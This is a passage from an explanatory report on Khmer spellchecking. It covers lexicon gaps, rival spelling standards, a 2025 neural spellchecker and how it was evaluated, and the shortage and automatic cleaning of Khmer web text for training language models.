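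Personal names such as ប៊ុនឡេង (Bunleng) are usually missing from the official dictionary, and Khmer has no capital letters to mark them as names. In a test by Buoy and colleagues, two existing checkers each flagged more than half the names. Adding names to the word list, as SBBIC did, helps with common ones, but parents and businesses keep inventing more.

### Which spelling the lexicon enforces

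Some Khmer words can be spelled with or without a subscript. The word for "price" can be តម្លៃ, with an *l* stacked under an *m*, or តំលៃ, where a small circle above the first consonant stands for the *m*. They sound the same, but they look different on screen and are two edits apart, so normalizing the encoding does not merge them. If the lexicon has only the stacked form, a checker will flag the other.

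Cambodians have argued about such spellings for over a century. *The Establishment of the National Language in Twentieth-Century Cambodia* (Sasagawa, 2015) describes how a dictionary committee founded in 1915 split between two styles. Etymological spelling keeps the silent letters of words from Sanskrit and Pali, while phonemic spelling stays close to pronunciation. A new committee that included Chuon Nath chose the etymological style in 1926, and his dictionary made it the standard.

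In 1972, reformers who wanted fewer letters and easier schooling proposed តំលៃ in place of តម្លៃ, កំនើត in place of កំណើត ("birth"), and អោយ in place of ឲ្យ ("give"). The government accepted the new spellings for schools and the media, and its successors confirmed them in 1985. Prime Minister Hun Sen ordered a return to Chuon Nath's spelling in March 2009, according to Sasagawa, or in 2010, according to Rost. He argued that using several written standards was holding the country back economically.

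Both the traditional and the reformed spellings have drawbacks. Seng and colleagues wrote 20 basic rules for turning Khmer spelling into sound, but the rules worked for only 11,000 of the 18,000 words in the Chuon Nath list. This supports the reformers' complaint that the traditional spelling is hard to learn. The reform, however, was partial and created some new ambiguities. For example, the new spelling of "birth" uses a consonant from the other of the two Khmer consonant series, so a reader can't tell which of two vowel sounds to use.

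A lexicon that follows Chuon Nath therefore flags spellings that many adults learned at school. Sasagawa reports that most people accept either ឲ្យ or អោយ. Even official usage includes a third form, ឱ្យ, which begins with a slightly different vowel letter from ឲ្យ. AKP, the state news agency, used this form in the headline of a 2026 report on a forum about correct Khmer.

SBBIC follows Chuon Nath's spelling "in most cases". Buoy and colleagues treat every spelling outside the 2022 dictionary as an error, but that dictionary accepts both ពណ៌នា and ព័ណ៌នា for "describe". When their program suggested one and the test listed the other as correct, they had to count a valid correction as a failure. A ministry that must follow the official standard has good reason to use a strict list. For most other writers, a checker could mark alternative spellings differently from mistakes, but it would need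 a lexicon that links each word's variants.

### How missing words become false alarms

Suppose that 2% of the words in a text are misspelled, and that another 8% are correct but missing from the lexicon. Both percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how the two kinds of flag mix. In 1,000 words, the checker flags all 20 misspelled words and all 80 unlisted ones. Only 20 of its 100 flags, or one in five, mark a real error. If m is the share of words that are misspelled and u the share that are correct but unlisted,

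share of flags that mark real errors = m / (m + u).

The result is sensitive to small gaps in coverage because most words in a text are correct. With misspellings fixed at 2%, it changes as follows:

| Correct but unlisted words | Flags per 1,000 words | Flags that mark a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 170 | 12% |
| 8% | 100 | 20% |
| 2% | 40 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 80% |

Even if a lexicon covers 98% of the correct words in a text, about half of the words it flags would be false alarms. For a writer who makes more mistakes, a larger share of the flagged words would be real errors, although the lexicon would be no better.

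The calculation also assumes that no misspelling matches another listed word. Khmer has many homophones, words that sound alike but are spelled differently. When Born and colleagues surveyed 108 Khmer speakers, 55% named អនុវត្ត and អនុវត្តន៍, two forms related to "implement", among the most confusing. A writer who picks the wrong one still produces a correctly spelled word, which a checker can't catch by looking words up in a list. If 5 of the 20 errors in the example were of this kind, only 15 of the checker's 95 flags (16%) would mark real errors. A longer lexicon reduces false alarms but makes these matches more likely.

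### Whether English-style affix rules would help

An English lexicon can list a word once and use rules to produce its other forms. Hunspell, the open-source spellchecker that LibreOffice uses, combines a word list with a file of rules for adding prefixes and suffixes. Its manual gives a three-line example of a word list: *hello*, *try/B* and *work/AB*. The letter A allows the prefix *re-*, and B allows the past ending, which is *-ed* after most letters but replaces a final *y* with *-ied*. The program therefore accepts seven words: *hello*, *try*, *tried*, *work*, *worked*, *rework* and *reworked*. It rejects *rehello* because *hello* is not marked with an A.

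The same method works for the Khmer prefix អ្នក. An editor could attach a letter to each action verb, and a single rule would then accept both ផឹក and អ្នកផឹក from one line of the word list. The spellchecker would miss few real errors as a result, because អ្នក also means "you", so the same string is normally valid as two words. Khmer also once formed nouns by inserting sounds inside a verb, as in ដើរ ("walk") and ដំណើរ ("travel"). Reformers in the 1960s tried to revive this, but according to Sasagawa most of their new words did not spread, so editors can list the established nouns individually.

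Affix rules do not find word boundaries, however, as a developer noted about Thai in Apache OpenOffice's *Issue 43583*. They would help only where the segmenter keeps a compound whole. If it separates អ្នក from ផឹក, the checker finds both in an ordinary word list.

Accepting every compound whose parts are in the lexicon would be riskier. Buoy and colleagues give a common misspelling of ទស្សនទាន ("concept"), ទស្សនៈទាន. Both parts of the misspelling are valid on their own, but the first should lose its final sign inside the compound, much as *try* loses its *y* in *tried*. A checker that tested only the parts would miss the mistake, so Khmer needs rules tied to particular words, which people who know the language have to write.

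Generating too many words can also make a program worse at choosing among them. *Coverage Governs Accuracy* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Manchu, a language of north-eastern China that builds words by adding chains of suffixes to a root. The study's program read images of single words and could output only words in its lexicon. Combining 2,879 roots with 181 suffix chains produced about 510,000 candidate words to add to a dictionary of 29,000.

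Adding the 250,000 most probable candidates helped most where the training data contained the root but not that combination of root and suffixes. Averaged over distinct words of this kind, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 86.3%. Over all the test images, it rose only from 82.4% to 84.2%, and adding every candidate lowered it to 81.5%. Many of the extra words resembled the right answer and competed with it. The best result, 85.5%, came from keeping the original dictionary and letting the program output an unlisted word when the image was strong evidence for it.

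Reading images is a different task from checking spelling, and Manchu suffixes combine in far more ways than the few Khmer affixes discussed here. In a Khmer spellchecker, the competition that Yu and colleagues found would mainly affect suggestions, where a rare generated compound could displace the word the writer meant. The checker could avoid this by accepting such compounds when a user types them but not suggesting them as corrections.

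## A Khmer spellchecker step by step

Khmer spellcheckers have existed for about twenty years. Most look words up in a list and suggest the nearest entries, so they handle uncertain word boundaries, unlisted compounds, names and variant spellings poorly. The spellchecker that Buoy and colleagues at Cambodia's Techo Startup Center presented in November 2025 adds components for dividing compounds, recognizing names, comparing sounds and assessing context.

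### Earlier tools

Puthick Hok's 2005 spellchecker used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers the most probable hidden sequence from the visible text. According to Buoy and colleagues, it corrected character clusters or syllables one at a time and then joined them into words. This approach fails when every syllable is valid but the whole word is wrong, as in the common misspelling of the Khmer word for "concept". According to khspell, users of Hok's prototype could open only plain text files, could not edit them directly, and could replace a word only with one of the program's suggestions. The prototype also segmented Khmer badly next to Latin letters and did not recognize numbers such as 2006. In July 2006 it was still below khspell's target of 95% accuracy.

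The free checkers that followed rely on word lists. SBBIC's runs on Hunspell. Whenever a user wrongly joins two words, Hunspell suggests separating them with a visible space, which the user must then replace with a zero-width one. SBBIC asked for a change to Hunspell to fix this. Another free program, *Khmer + English Spell Checker*, takes 44,700 words from the 2022 official dictionary and looks for corrections up to two edits away. Its English half has 82,765 words and a list of word pairs, which can help it choose a correction that suits the neighbouring word, but its Khmer half has only single words and their frequencies. KhmerLang, an open-source checker, flags words and suggests corrections but leaves the choice to the user.

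NextSpell, a commercial checker, is largely the work of one programmer, Danh Hong. It underlines a suspected mistake in red. If its database contains a correction, it makes the change and underlines it in blue (Hong Raksmey, 2023, *Khmer Unicode creator developing ‘AI’ spell check*). Danh Hong told Cambodianess that NextSpell could catch more than 60% of misspellings (*Khmer Spell Check Founder Starts From Scratch*). He had worked with volunteers from the Khmer Writers Association on a project that, according to The Phnom Penh Post, needed about $40,000 and two years. The money ran short and he went back to working alone.

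Some older Khmer checkers have high published scores. Born and colleagues cite 97% for a Microsoft Word add-on that helps students at a university in Vietnam, and 92.43% for a program that deals with misspellings that sound like the right word. The second figure is the share of misspellings that the program detected. A checker that flagged every word would score 100% on that measure, so the score is weak evidence of how useful the program is.

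### Dividing the sentence and setting names aside

Buoy and colleagues illustrate their method with the compound សាលារៀន ("school"), which joins the words for "hall" and "study". A writer might end it with ង (*ng*) instead of ន (*n*), giving សាលារៀង. The sentence "I go to school" would then be written ខ្ញុំទៅសាលារៀង.

The program first divides the sentence into words. A segmenter that has learned only from correct text may break a misspelled word in the wrong place, and the later steps would then try to correct the fragments. To teach the segmenter to find the edges of misspelled words, Buoy and colleagues randomly deleted, replaced or added characters in the training sentences. For example, they changed កណ្តាល ("middle") to កណ្តា, កន្តាល and កណ្តាលរ.

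The segmenter is a small neural network based on the design of Llama 2, Meta's language model. Llama 2 normally uses only the text before the point it is predicting. Buoy and colleagues removed that restriction, so the segmenter can use the whole sentence at every character. It marks boundaries between words differently from joins inside compounds and joins between a word and its prefix or suffix. For the example, it should return ខ្ញុំ | ទៅ | សាលា_រៀង, where the underscore marks a join inside a compound. If it split សាលា and រៀង into separate words and the lexicon listed both, the checker would miss the mistake.

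On a test set, the segmenter had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88, averaged over the different marks. The marks it makes are nearly always right, but it misses about one in eight. As with the 2021 network, the training and test sentences both came from the conditional random field tool, so the score partly measures agreement with that tool. The paper gives no separate score for misspelled text, so it is unclear how much the deliberate errors helped.

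At the same time, a second network with almost the same design labels each character as part of a name or not, and the checker skips the names. Buoy and colleagues trained this network on the English datasets they had put through Google Translate and corrected by hand. Translation provides labelled Khmer sentences quickly, but most of the people and places in English datasets are probably not Cambodian, so the network may learn to recognise foreign names in Khmer letters better than Cambodian ones. It was about 92.5% accurate on its own test data, though Buoy and colleagues do not specify whether that counts characters or whole names.

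The published steps do not include normalization, although Buoy and colleagues had used it in their 2021 search system. A developer would have to add normalization before using the checker on ordinary documents.

### Candidates by spelling and by sound

For each word that is neither a name nor in the lexicon, the program searches the 2022 official dictionary for the nearest entries and keeps the best three within three edits. It searches for a compound as a whole and then for each of its parts, so here it looks for entries close to សាលារៀង, សាលា and រៀង. If the dictionary lists the compound for "school", the program finds it one substitution away. Otherwise it can keep សាលា, change រៀង to រៀន and join the two. The second part could also become រឿង ("story"), which is one substitution from រៀង too, so the program cannot choose between រៀន and រឿង by distance alone.

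Searching the parts helps with misspelled compounds that are not in the dictionary. Buoy and colleagues do not explain how the program treats an unlisted compound whose parts are all valid. Such a compound could be an ordinary word, such as អ្នកផឹក ("alcoholic"), or a mistake, such as the misspelling of "concept".

The program also compares words by sound. This lets it find the right word for the misspelling mentioned earlier, which is six edits away from the Khmer title of the Reamker, the Cambodian version of the Ramayana. Both spellings sound like *riem-kee*, so the distance between their pronunciations is zero. The program converts the misspelled word into a string of sounds using grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, which predicts a word's pronunciation from its spelling. It then finds dictionary words with similar strings and returns their spellings as candidates.

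Comparing a word with every entry in a large dictionary can be slow. In their 2021 system, Buoy and colleagues used a faster method called SymSpell, which works only with deletions. The program prepares shortened versions of every dictionary word in advance, then shortens the typed word in the same way. It calculates the full edit distance only for pairs that share a shortened form, such as *receive* and *recieve*, which both become *receve* when the *i* is deleted. The method works equally well on strings of sounds.

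Buoy and colleagues compared the two kinds of search with SBBIC's checker on five misspelled words. For a misspelling of "Thursday", the search by sound found the right word, while the search by spelling and SBBIC's checker found nothing. For a misspelling of "song", only the search by sound returned both the official spelling, ចម្រៀង, and the variant ចំរៀង. The researchers chose the five words themselves, so the comparison shows what the method can do but not how often it helps.

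Their test with about 10,000 news articles better shows the practical value. A search for the misspelling of "song" returned no articles, while a search for either of the two suggested spellings returned 239, of which 231 contained the official form. The two common spellings of "clothes" appeared in 59 and 58 articles, and a search for either found 111. A search engine can include all the spellings that share a pronunciation, regardless of which is correct, whereas a spellchecker that follows the official dictionary has to reject one of them.

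The quality of the search by sound depends on the predicted pronunciations. The usual measure is the character error rate,

CER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the prediction into the correct string, and N is the length of the correct string. In 2025, Buoy and colleagues reported a rate of 6.6% for a model trained on a public Google dataset, against about 7.1% for an older statistical method. Their 2021 model had a rate of 6.5%, so the newer design brought no visible gain. If errors were independent, a word with ten sounds would come out entirely right about half the time (0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real errors tend to cluster in difficult words, so the true share is probably higher. A consistent error may also do no harm, because the program can make the same mistake in the misspelling and in the right word and still match them.

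More data appears to improve this component substantially. *MekongPhon* (Shurtz, Richardson and Richardson, 2026) presents 1.3 million Khmer spellings paired with pronunciations. Models trained on those pairs had a character error rate below 2%. At 2%, the same calculation gives about 82% of ten-sound words entirely right. The test sets differ, so the improvement may be smaller than the two rates suggest. Shurtz and colleagues have released their data and models, so a developer could put one of the models into the spellchecker and measure whether the corrections improve.

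The search by sound does not help when a writer confuses two homophones that are both in the dictionary, such as ខ្លា ("tiger") and ក្លា ("brave"), because the program looks for alternatives only when a word is not in the dictionary. In the survey by Born and colleagues, 68.5% of the Khmer speakers had no tool or technique for such mistakes. Most of the components for catching them exist. A checker could list the homophones of every word and use a language model to choose the one that fits the sentence, but it would risk replacing correct words.

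### Choosing with a language model

The last step chooses among the candidates by the sentence each would produce. If H is a possible corrected sentence, the program picks

Ĥ = argmax p(H),

which means the sentence H with the highest probability p(H). Buoy and colleagues calculate p(H) with a language model that they trained on about 300,000 Khmer news articles and Wikipedia pages. It predicts text one character at a time, so for a sentence with characters c₁, c₂, …, c_n

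p(H) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × … × p(c_n | c₁, …, c_{n−1}).

In the example, the model should give "I go to school" a much higher probability than a sentence that ends in "hall story", because សាលារៀន ("school") is a common word and often follows "go". The program therefore suggests ខ្ញុំទៅសាលារៀន.

Because the language model works with characters, it needs no word boundaries and can score a compound that was not in its training data. However, the number of possible sentences grows quickly with the number of misspelled words. With three candidates for each word, three misspelled words give 27 combinations and five give 243. The published tests checked one word in each sentence, so they do not show how well the program corrects badly misspelled text.

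Unlike the noisy-channel model, this formula leaves out the chance that someone who means a given word would type the misspelling. The spellchecker uses edit distance to choose the candidates but not to rank them, so a word three edits away isn't penalized relative to a word one edit away. The formula also puts longer corrections at a disadvantage, because each additional character multiplies the score by at most one.

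### How many mistakes it corrects

No standard Khmer test set existed, so Buoy and colleagues made their own. They collected 321 common misspellings and had Anthropic's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short sentence containing each one. In a sentence about joining an association that helps orphans, the word for "association" has a silent ending wrongly added. They counted a correction as successful if the right word was among the program's first one, two or three suggestions.

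| Edits from the right word | Words | Right first suggestion | Right within two | Right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 80.8% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 119 | 80.7% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 24 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 321 | 80.4% | 87.5% | 91.9% |

The abstract's accuracy of "up to 94.4%" covers only the 177 words that were one edit from the right spelling, and it counts a word as corrected if the right spelling is among three suggestions. A program that corrects text automatically has to choose one suggestion, so the relevant figure is 80.4%. That figure is based on 321 words, which gives it a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, even if the list is a fair sample of common misspellings. For the 24 words that were three edits away, the margin is about 17 points.

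The first suggestion was wrong for 63 words. For 37 of them, the right word came second or third, so the program had found it but the language model ranked another word higher. For the other 26, including all six failures at three edits, the right word was not among the first three suggestions. The program did correct the one word that was four edits away, even though the limit was three. It must have found the word by sound or by correcting its parts separately. Buoy and colleagues did not test the system with each component removed in turn, so the results do not show how much the search by sound or the language model contributed.

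On the same sentences, NextSpell corrected 9.9% of the misspellings, changed 1.2% to the wrong word, detected 79.3% without correcting them, and missed 9.6%. It is fairly good at finding these mistakes, but it scores low mostly because its database has no correction for many of them, so it only marks them in red. When it did make a change, it was right about 89% of the time. Because NextSpell inserts a single correction, its 9.9% is best compared with the newer system's 80.4%.

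To test names, Buoy and colleagues took 108 common personal names and again had the chatbot write the sentences. A checker passed if it left the name alone. Their system passed 99.1% of the time (107 of 108), NextSpell 46.3% and KhmerLang 32.4%. All three sample sentences they print have "Mr" or "Mrs" before the name, with spaces around it. If the rest are similar, a program could do well by learning that a name follows a title. Names without titles, and names of companies and villages, would be a harder test.

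### Where it fails

The failures Buoy and colleagues describe match the method's weaknesses. In a sentence about needing a licence to open a business, the writer meant អាជ្ញាបត្រ, but the program suggested អាជ្ញាបណ្ណ, which also means "licence". It made a similar choice between two words for "intimate". In each case the language model favoured the more common word, although the typed letters fit the other one better. Both replacements keep the meaning of the sentence, so a reader would lose little, but the program changed the writer's word instead of correcting its spelling.

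Buoy and colleagues suggest reducing the influence of the language model. One way to do so would be to choose the sentence that maximises

log p(H) − λ × d,

where d is the distance between what the writer typed and the correction, and λ sets the price of each edit. With λ at zero, the ranking is the same as now. A higher value would favour corrections that stay close to the typed letters. To choose λ, a developer would need examples of real misspellings together with the words their writers intended.

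The program can also fail before the ranking. In a phrase meaning "life skills", the writer had misspelled both halves. The program found the right correction for "skills" but not for "life", so no combination that reached the language model was correct. The word for "life", ជីវិត, has only five characters. Many other short words are within three edits of a misspelling of it, and because the program keeps only three candidates, they can displace the right one. Keeping more candidates would help here, but it would also increase the risk that the language model ranks a common but wrong word first.

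### What the tests leave out

Chatbot sentences may be simpler and more uniform than what people write, and each contains only one deliberate mistake. The mistakes are more realistic than random typing errors because they come from a list of common misspellings. In this respect the Khmer test is better than many for under-served languages. *Contextual Tamil Spelling and Grammar Correction Using Progressively Fine-Tuned Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a corrector for Tamil, a language with far more speakers than Khmer. All the errors used to train and test it are artificial, because no public collection of real, labelled Tamil misspellings exists.

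A more serious gap is that the program checked only the 321 words known to be wrong. Buoy and colleagues limited the check to these words because Claude's sentences might contain other spellings that differ from the official dictionary. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the program flags ordinary correct words. The names test covers only one source of false alarms, and new compounds, loanwords and variant spellings may cause many more.

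Even a low false-alarm rate can make a spellchecker tiresome. *Grammatical Error Correction for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that its best neural model for Zarma, a West African language, detected 95.8% of artificial spelling errors with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. If the false-positive rate applies to each correct word and 2% of words are misspelled, as in the earlier calculation for lexicons, only about a third of the model's flags would mark real errors. A Khmer checker could have the same problem and still score 91.9% on the 321 misspellings. Its developers could check by running it on carefully edited Khmer text, such as school textbooks, and counting the flags.

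The comparisons with other checkers also give the new system an advantage. Buoy and colleagues judged spellings by the 2022 official dictionary, which their own program uses, while NextSpell and KhmerLang have their own lexicons. NextSpell missed 9.6% of the misspellings, but some of those spellings may be correct according to its lexicon. It also had to find the mistakes in whole sentences, while the new system checked only words already known to be wrong. KhmerLang offers suggestions, but Buoy and colleagues tested it only on names. They did not include SBBIC's checker in the 2025 tests.

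None of this is likely to account for the whole difference between 9.9% and 80.4%, because NextSpell had no correction for most of the words. But it does mean that how large the improvement would be for someone writing an ordinary document is unknown. Danh Hong estimated that NextSpell catches more than 60% of mistakes, which is much lower than the 90.4% it detected here. The program may have improved since then, or common misspellings may be easier to detect than the full range of mistakes people make.

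### How English compares

In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three large language models on English essays, mostly by learners. They trained two of the models further on corrected essays and used the third without further training. The models corrected between 94.7% and 96.2% of the spelling errors.

| | Khmer | English |
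|---|---|---|
| Study | Buoy and colleagues | Labib and colleagues |
| Text | short sentences by a chatbot | essays by people |
| Spelling errors | 321 common misspellings, one in each sentence | whatever the writers got wrong |
| Words checked | only the known misspellings | the whole text |
| Errors corrected at the first attempt | 80.4% | 94.7–96.2% |
| False insertions | not measured | 6.0–11.1% |

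The gap of about 15 points between these figures is not a reliable measure of the difference between the two languages. The English models had to find the errors as well as correct them, which is harder and suggests that the real gap is larger. On the other hand, 45% of the Khmer misspellings were two or more edits from the right word, and a list of common misspellings may contain harder words than an ordinary essay. The English models are also much bigger than the one that ranks Khmer candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate the difficulty of the language from the size of the model. Labib and colleagues add that their models may have seen the test essays during training, which would inflate the English scores.

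The English study also shows why false alarms are hard to count. Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 corrections of all kinds that differed from the official answers, and found about 74% of them equally good or better. Scoring strictly against the official answers therefore makes a corrector look worse than it is. Counting false alarms in Khmer would take even more care, because many Khmer words have two spellings in common use.

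### Large language models as Khmer spellcheckers

A general language model could replace the whole chain of components by reading a sentence and writing out a corrected version. Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, tested this approach in nine languages, though not in Khmer. They trained models on pairs of misspelled and corrected sentences and scored the corrections with

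F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. This version of the F-score gives more weight to precision, on the view that a wrong correction is worse than a missed error.

Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, has about as many speakers as Khmer. With about 5,000 training sentences in each language, Google's Gemma 2 scored 87.2 out of 100 in French and 62.3 in Sinhala. Hunspell, a word-list program, scored much lower in both languages, with 36.8 in French and 35.8 in Sinhala, so Gemma 2's advantage was far larger in French. The test sentences differ between the languages, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of errors they contain. With about 510,000 Sinhala training sentences, Gemma 2's score rose to 82.9. Gunathilake and colleagues also found that 5,000 sentences with artificial errors were enough for large language models to beat the older programs.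 A Khmer team could produce that many from clean text, though it would still need real mistakes for a fair test.

There appears to be no published test of how well the general chatbots of 2026 correct Khmer spelling. *Model Selection for Homophone Spelling Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (Born, May and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 papers and concludes that large language models are the most accurate option where there is enough data and computing power, but its Khmer case study is a conceptual analysis with no experiment. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) compares models that write in Khmer, using open-ended questions on topics from the Cambodian school curriculum. A model can answer such questions well and still be unable to find a misspelling in someone else's text, or to correct it without rewriting the rest.

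Buoy and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they thought it was the best model for Khmer at the time, but they did not trust it to follow the official spelling. Current models are far more capable than that 2024 model, so their caution is weak evidence about chatbots today. Their 321 misspellings could be a starting point for a new test if people wrote new sentences for them. The test would also need correct passages, to measure how often a chatbot changes words that were right, and instructions specifying which spelling standard to follow.

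## How little Khmer text there is to learn from

Khmer is short of both plain text, which the language model in a spellchecker learns from, and labelled text, which the segmenter and the name recogniser learn from.

### Plain text from the web

Developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages for anyone to download. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extracted and cleaned the non-English text from 96 of the organisation's crawls, which span 2013 to April 2024. The table shows their counts for Khmer and four other languages, and the number of Wikipedia articles each language had in December 2026.

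| Language | Words | Documents | Size | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 0.67 billion | 1.6 million | 8.7 GB | 13,177 |
| Burmese | 0.85 billion | 1.6 million | 12.4 GB | 113,672 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 3.0 million | 10.3 GB | 60,669 |
| Thai | 24.7 billion | 35.9 million | 278.7 GB | 190,524 |
| Vietnamese | 50.9 billion | 61.1 million | 319.8 GB | 1,306,718 |

Khmer makes up about 0.03% of the five billion documents in FineWeb2, compared with 0.7% for Thai and 1.2% for Vietnamese. English has a separate dataset, FineWeb, with 24 billion documents, or about 15,000 for every Khmer one. That ratio overstates the gap somewhat, because FineWeb2 removes duplicates across all crawls, while FineWeb removes them only within each crawl and can count a page ten times if it appears in ten crawls.

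*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection with 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion in nearly 200 other languages combined. English makes up 55% of those tokens, compared with 78% for FineWeb and FineWeb2 together.

The unit of measurement affects the comparison between languages. Word counts depend on how a program segments Khmer. File sizes avoid that problem but overstate the amount of Khmer relative to Vietnamese, because a Khmer character usually takes three bytes and a plain Latin letter takes one. Thai is the fairest comparison, since it is also written without spaces between words and each Thai character also takes three bytes. There is 37 times as much Thai text as Khmer by word count and 32 times as much by file size.

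Relative to the number of speakers, Khmer has about 35 words of web text for each native speaker. Icelandic has more than 3,400.

Sailor2's *sea-commoncrawl*, a separate collection for South-East Asian languages, also has little Khmer text. The first four of its five Khmer files add up to 5.4 GB, so the shortage does not come from one team's cleaning rules.

English Wikipedia has 7.27 million articles, 552 times as many as Khmer Wikipedia. But article counts are only a rough guide to how much text exists in a language. Vietnamese Wikipedia lets bots create articles, which inflates its total. Burmese has nearly nine times as many articles as Khmer but only 1.3 times as many words of web text. The classes that Joshi and colleagues sort languages into rely on Wikipedia page counts, so they have the same weakness.

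### Labelled data

People have to produce labels by hand, or at least correct them, so labelled datasets are far smaller than unlabelled ones. Two of the larger Khmer ones appeared in 2026. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* presents articles in three minority languages of Vietnam, sorted by topic. Its 27,808 Khmer documents come from the state broadcaster VOV and four regional outlets. Digital Divide Data's *Khmer ASR Cultural Dataset (V2)* pairs recordings about Cambodian culture with transcripts, for use in training speech recognition software.

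| Task | Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | Chea and colleagues | 97,340 sentences | word boundaries, most of them proposed by a program and corrected by people |
| Part-of-speech tagging | used by Buoy, Taing and Kor | 12,000 sentences | a part of speech for each word |
| Translation | Asian Language Treebank | about 20,000 sentences | English news translated into Khmer |
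| Topic classification | *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* | 27,808 documents | articles from outlets in Vietnam |
| Speech recognition | Digital Divide Data | 106.5 hours | 45,570 recordings by eight speakers |
| Pronunciation | Shurtz and colleagues | 1.3 million pairs | spellings with their pronunciations |
| Spelling correction | Buoy and colleagues | 321 words | common misspellings in chatbot-written sentences |

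Some of these sets are narrower than their size suggests. The eight speakers in the speech dataset supply about 13 hours each on average, so a recogniser trained only on it would learn from very few voices and could do badly with other accents. The articles from Vietnam are mostly edited official prose, chosen partly because such sources contain little informal language. The text is clean as a result, but a model trained on it would be poorly prepared for social media posts.

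Khmer has more data for the early steps of language processing than for the later ones. *Evaluation of Chunking Strategies for Effective Text Embedding in Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports high accuracy in segmentation and tagging but little research on dividing Khmer documents into passages for search. For summarization, Kaing and colleagues used the Khmer part of LR-Sum, a multilingual set of news articles with titles and summaries. They drew their test of headline generation from the same articles because Khmer had no formal benchmark for text generation in 2025.

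Developers sometimes repeat a small dataset to increase its share of the training mix. *Closing the Quality Gap in Low-Resource Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes training a speech generator on Khmer and Korean, with each Khmer clip repeated 2.81 times on average so that Khmer made up 40% of the mix instead of about 19%. Repetition stops the larger language from dominating the training, but it adds no new words or voices.

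### How automatic cleaning loses and contaminates text

Before a web page can enter a collection of Khmer text, a program has to identify it as Khmer. Most language identifiers compare short runs of characters with the patterns typical of each language, then give the most likely language and a confidence score. Developers discard pages whose score falls below a cut-off.

Even an accurate identifier can fill a small language's collection with text in other languages. Let r be the share of web pages in the small language, s the share of those pages that the program recognises, and f the share of all other pages that it mistakes for the small language. Then

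share of accepted pages in the right language = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f).

Suppose 0.01% of pages are in the language, and the program recognises 99% of those pages but also mislabels 0.1% of all other pages as being in the language. Only 9% of the pages it accepts will be in the right language. On a test set in which half the pages are in that language, that figure would be 99.9%, so a program can do well on a test and still collect mostly the wrong pages.

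Penedo and colleagues found that text from a larger related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's collection. Speakers who inspected samples of the Bosnian collection in HPLT 3.0 judged that 66% to 75% of the text was in the wrong language, mostly Serbian.

Khmer probably suffers much less from this kind of contamination. Hardly any other language with much text online uses the Khmer script, so a language identifier is unlikely to mistake a Thai or English page for Khmer. But no one appears to have checked this directly. Oepen and colleagues had speakers inspect samples in 23 languages, and Khmer was not among them.

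Losing genuine Khmer text may be a greater risk. Some earlier collections applied the same cut-off to every language: 70% confidence in one called mC4, which supplied much of the Khmer text for PrahokBART, and 50% in another. When Penedo and colleagues trained models with different cut-offs, Arabic and Russian did best above 80%, but Swahili did best at around 30%. A high uniform cut-off would therefore have thrown away useful Swahili. They chose a separate cut-off for each language instead:

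cut-off = max { 0.3, min { 0.9, median − standard deviation } },

where the median and standard deviation are those of the confidence scores for that language's pages. The formula adapts to languages on which identifiers are generally less confident.

Filtering by script can also remove text that mixes languages. Kaing and colleagues removed any document with more than 5% of its text in the wrong script, though they note that Khmer writers often leave English names in Latin letters. The brand and model names in a Khmer review of several phones could easily exceed that limit.

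Quality filters designed for English reject pages whose average word is unusually long or short. If a filter splits text at spaces, it counts a whole Khmer phrase as one very long word, and an ordinary article looks like gibberish. Penedo and colleagues avoided this by using a word segmenter suited to each language or, where none existed, to a related one. They set several thresholds using statistics from each language's Wikipedia. For Khmer, those statistics come from about 13,000 articles maintained by about 100 active editors.

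The filters were tested on Thai but not on Khmer. In the Thai test, filtering raised a trained model's average score from 11.0 to 11.9, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The gain is small, but it shows that such filters can help a language that, like Khmer, is written without spaces between words.

Some Khmer pages are damaged in a way that language identification cannot detect. Kaing and colleagues found web texts with a space after every word, probably added by a word segmenter. The writers' own spaces between phrases had been lost. The team treated any text with more than 0.2 spaces per character as damaged and removed all its spaces. This removed the false spacing but could not restore the original.

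### What more text buys

The cleaned text for PrahokBART contained 0.7 billion Khmer tokens and 3.5 billion English ones. Kaing and colleagues added the English partly because good Khmer text was scarce. They also pre-trained the model on smaller amounts of text to measure the effect of quantity. Pre-training is general training on plain text, before a model learns a particular task from labelled examples. The table also includes a smaller model that was not pre-trained, and mBART50, a 2020 model that covers 50 languages, including Khmer. Translation scores are ChrF, and scores for the other two tasks are Rouge-L.

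| Pre-training | Parameters | English to Khmer | Khmer to English | Summarization | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 million | 49.07 | 45.48 | 10.67 | 11.10 |
| 39 million tokens | 211 million | 49.03 | 44.21 | 8.81 | 12.66 |
| 401 million tokens | 211 million | 52.48 | 49.69 | 22.81 | 17.36 |
| 4.2 billion tokens | 211 million | 53.54 | 53.26 | 26.23 | 22.92 |
| mBART50 | 611 million | 52.47 | 50.32 | 19.67 | 20.42 |

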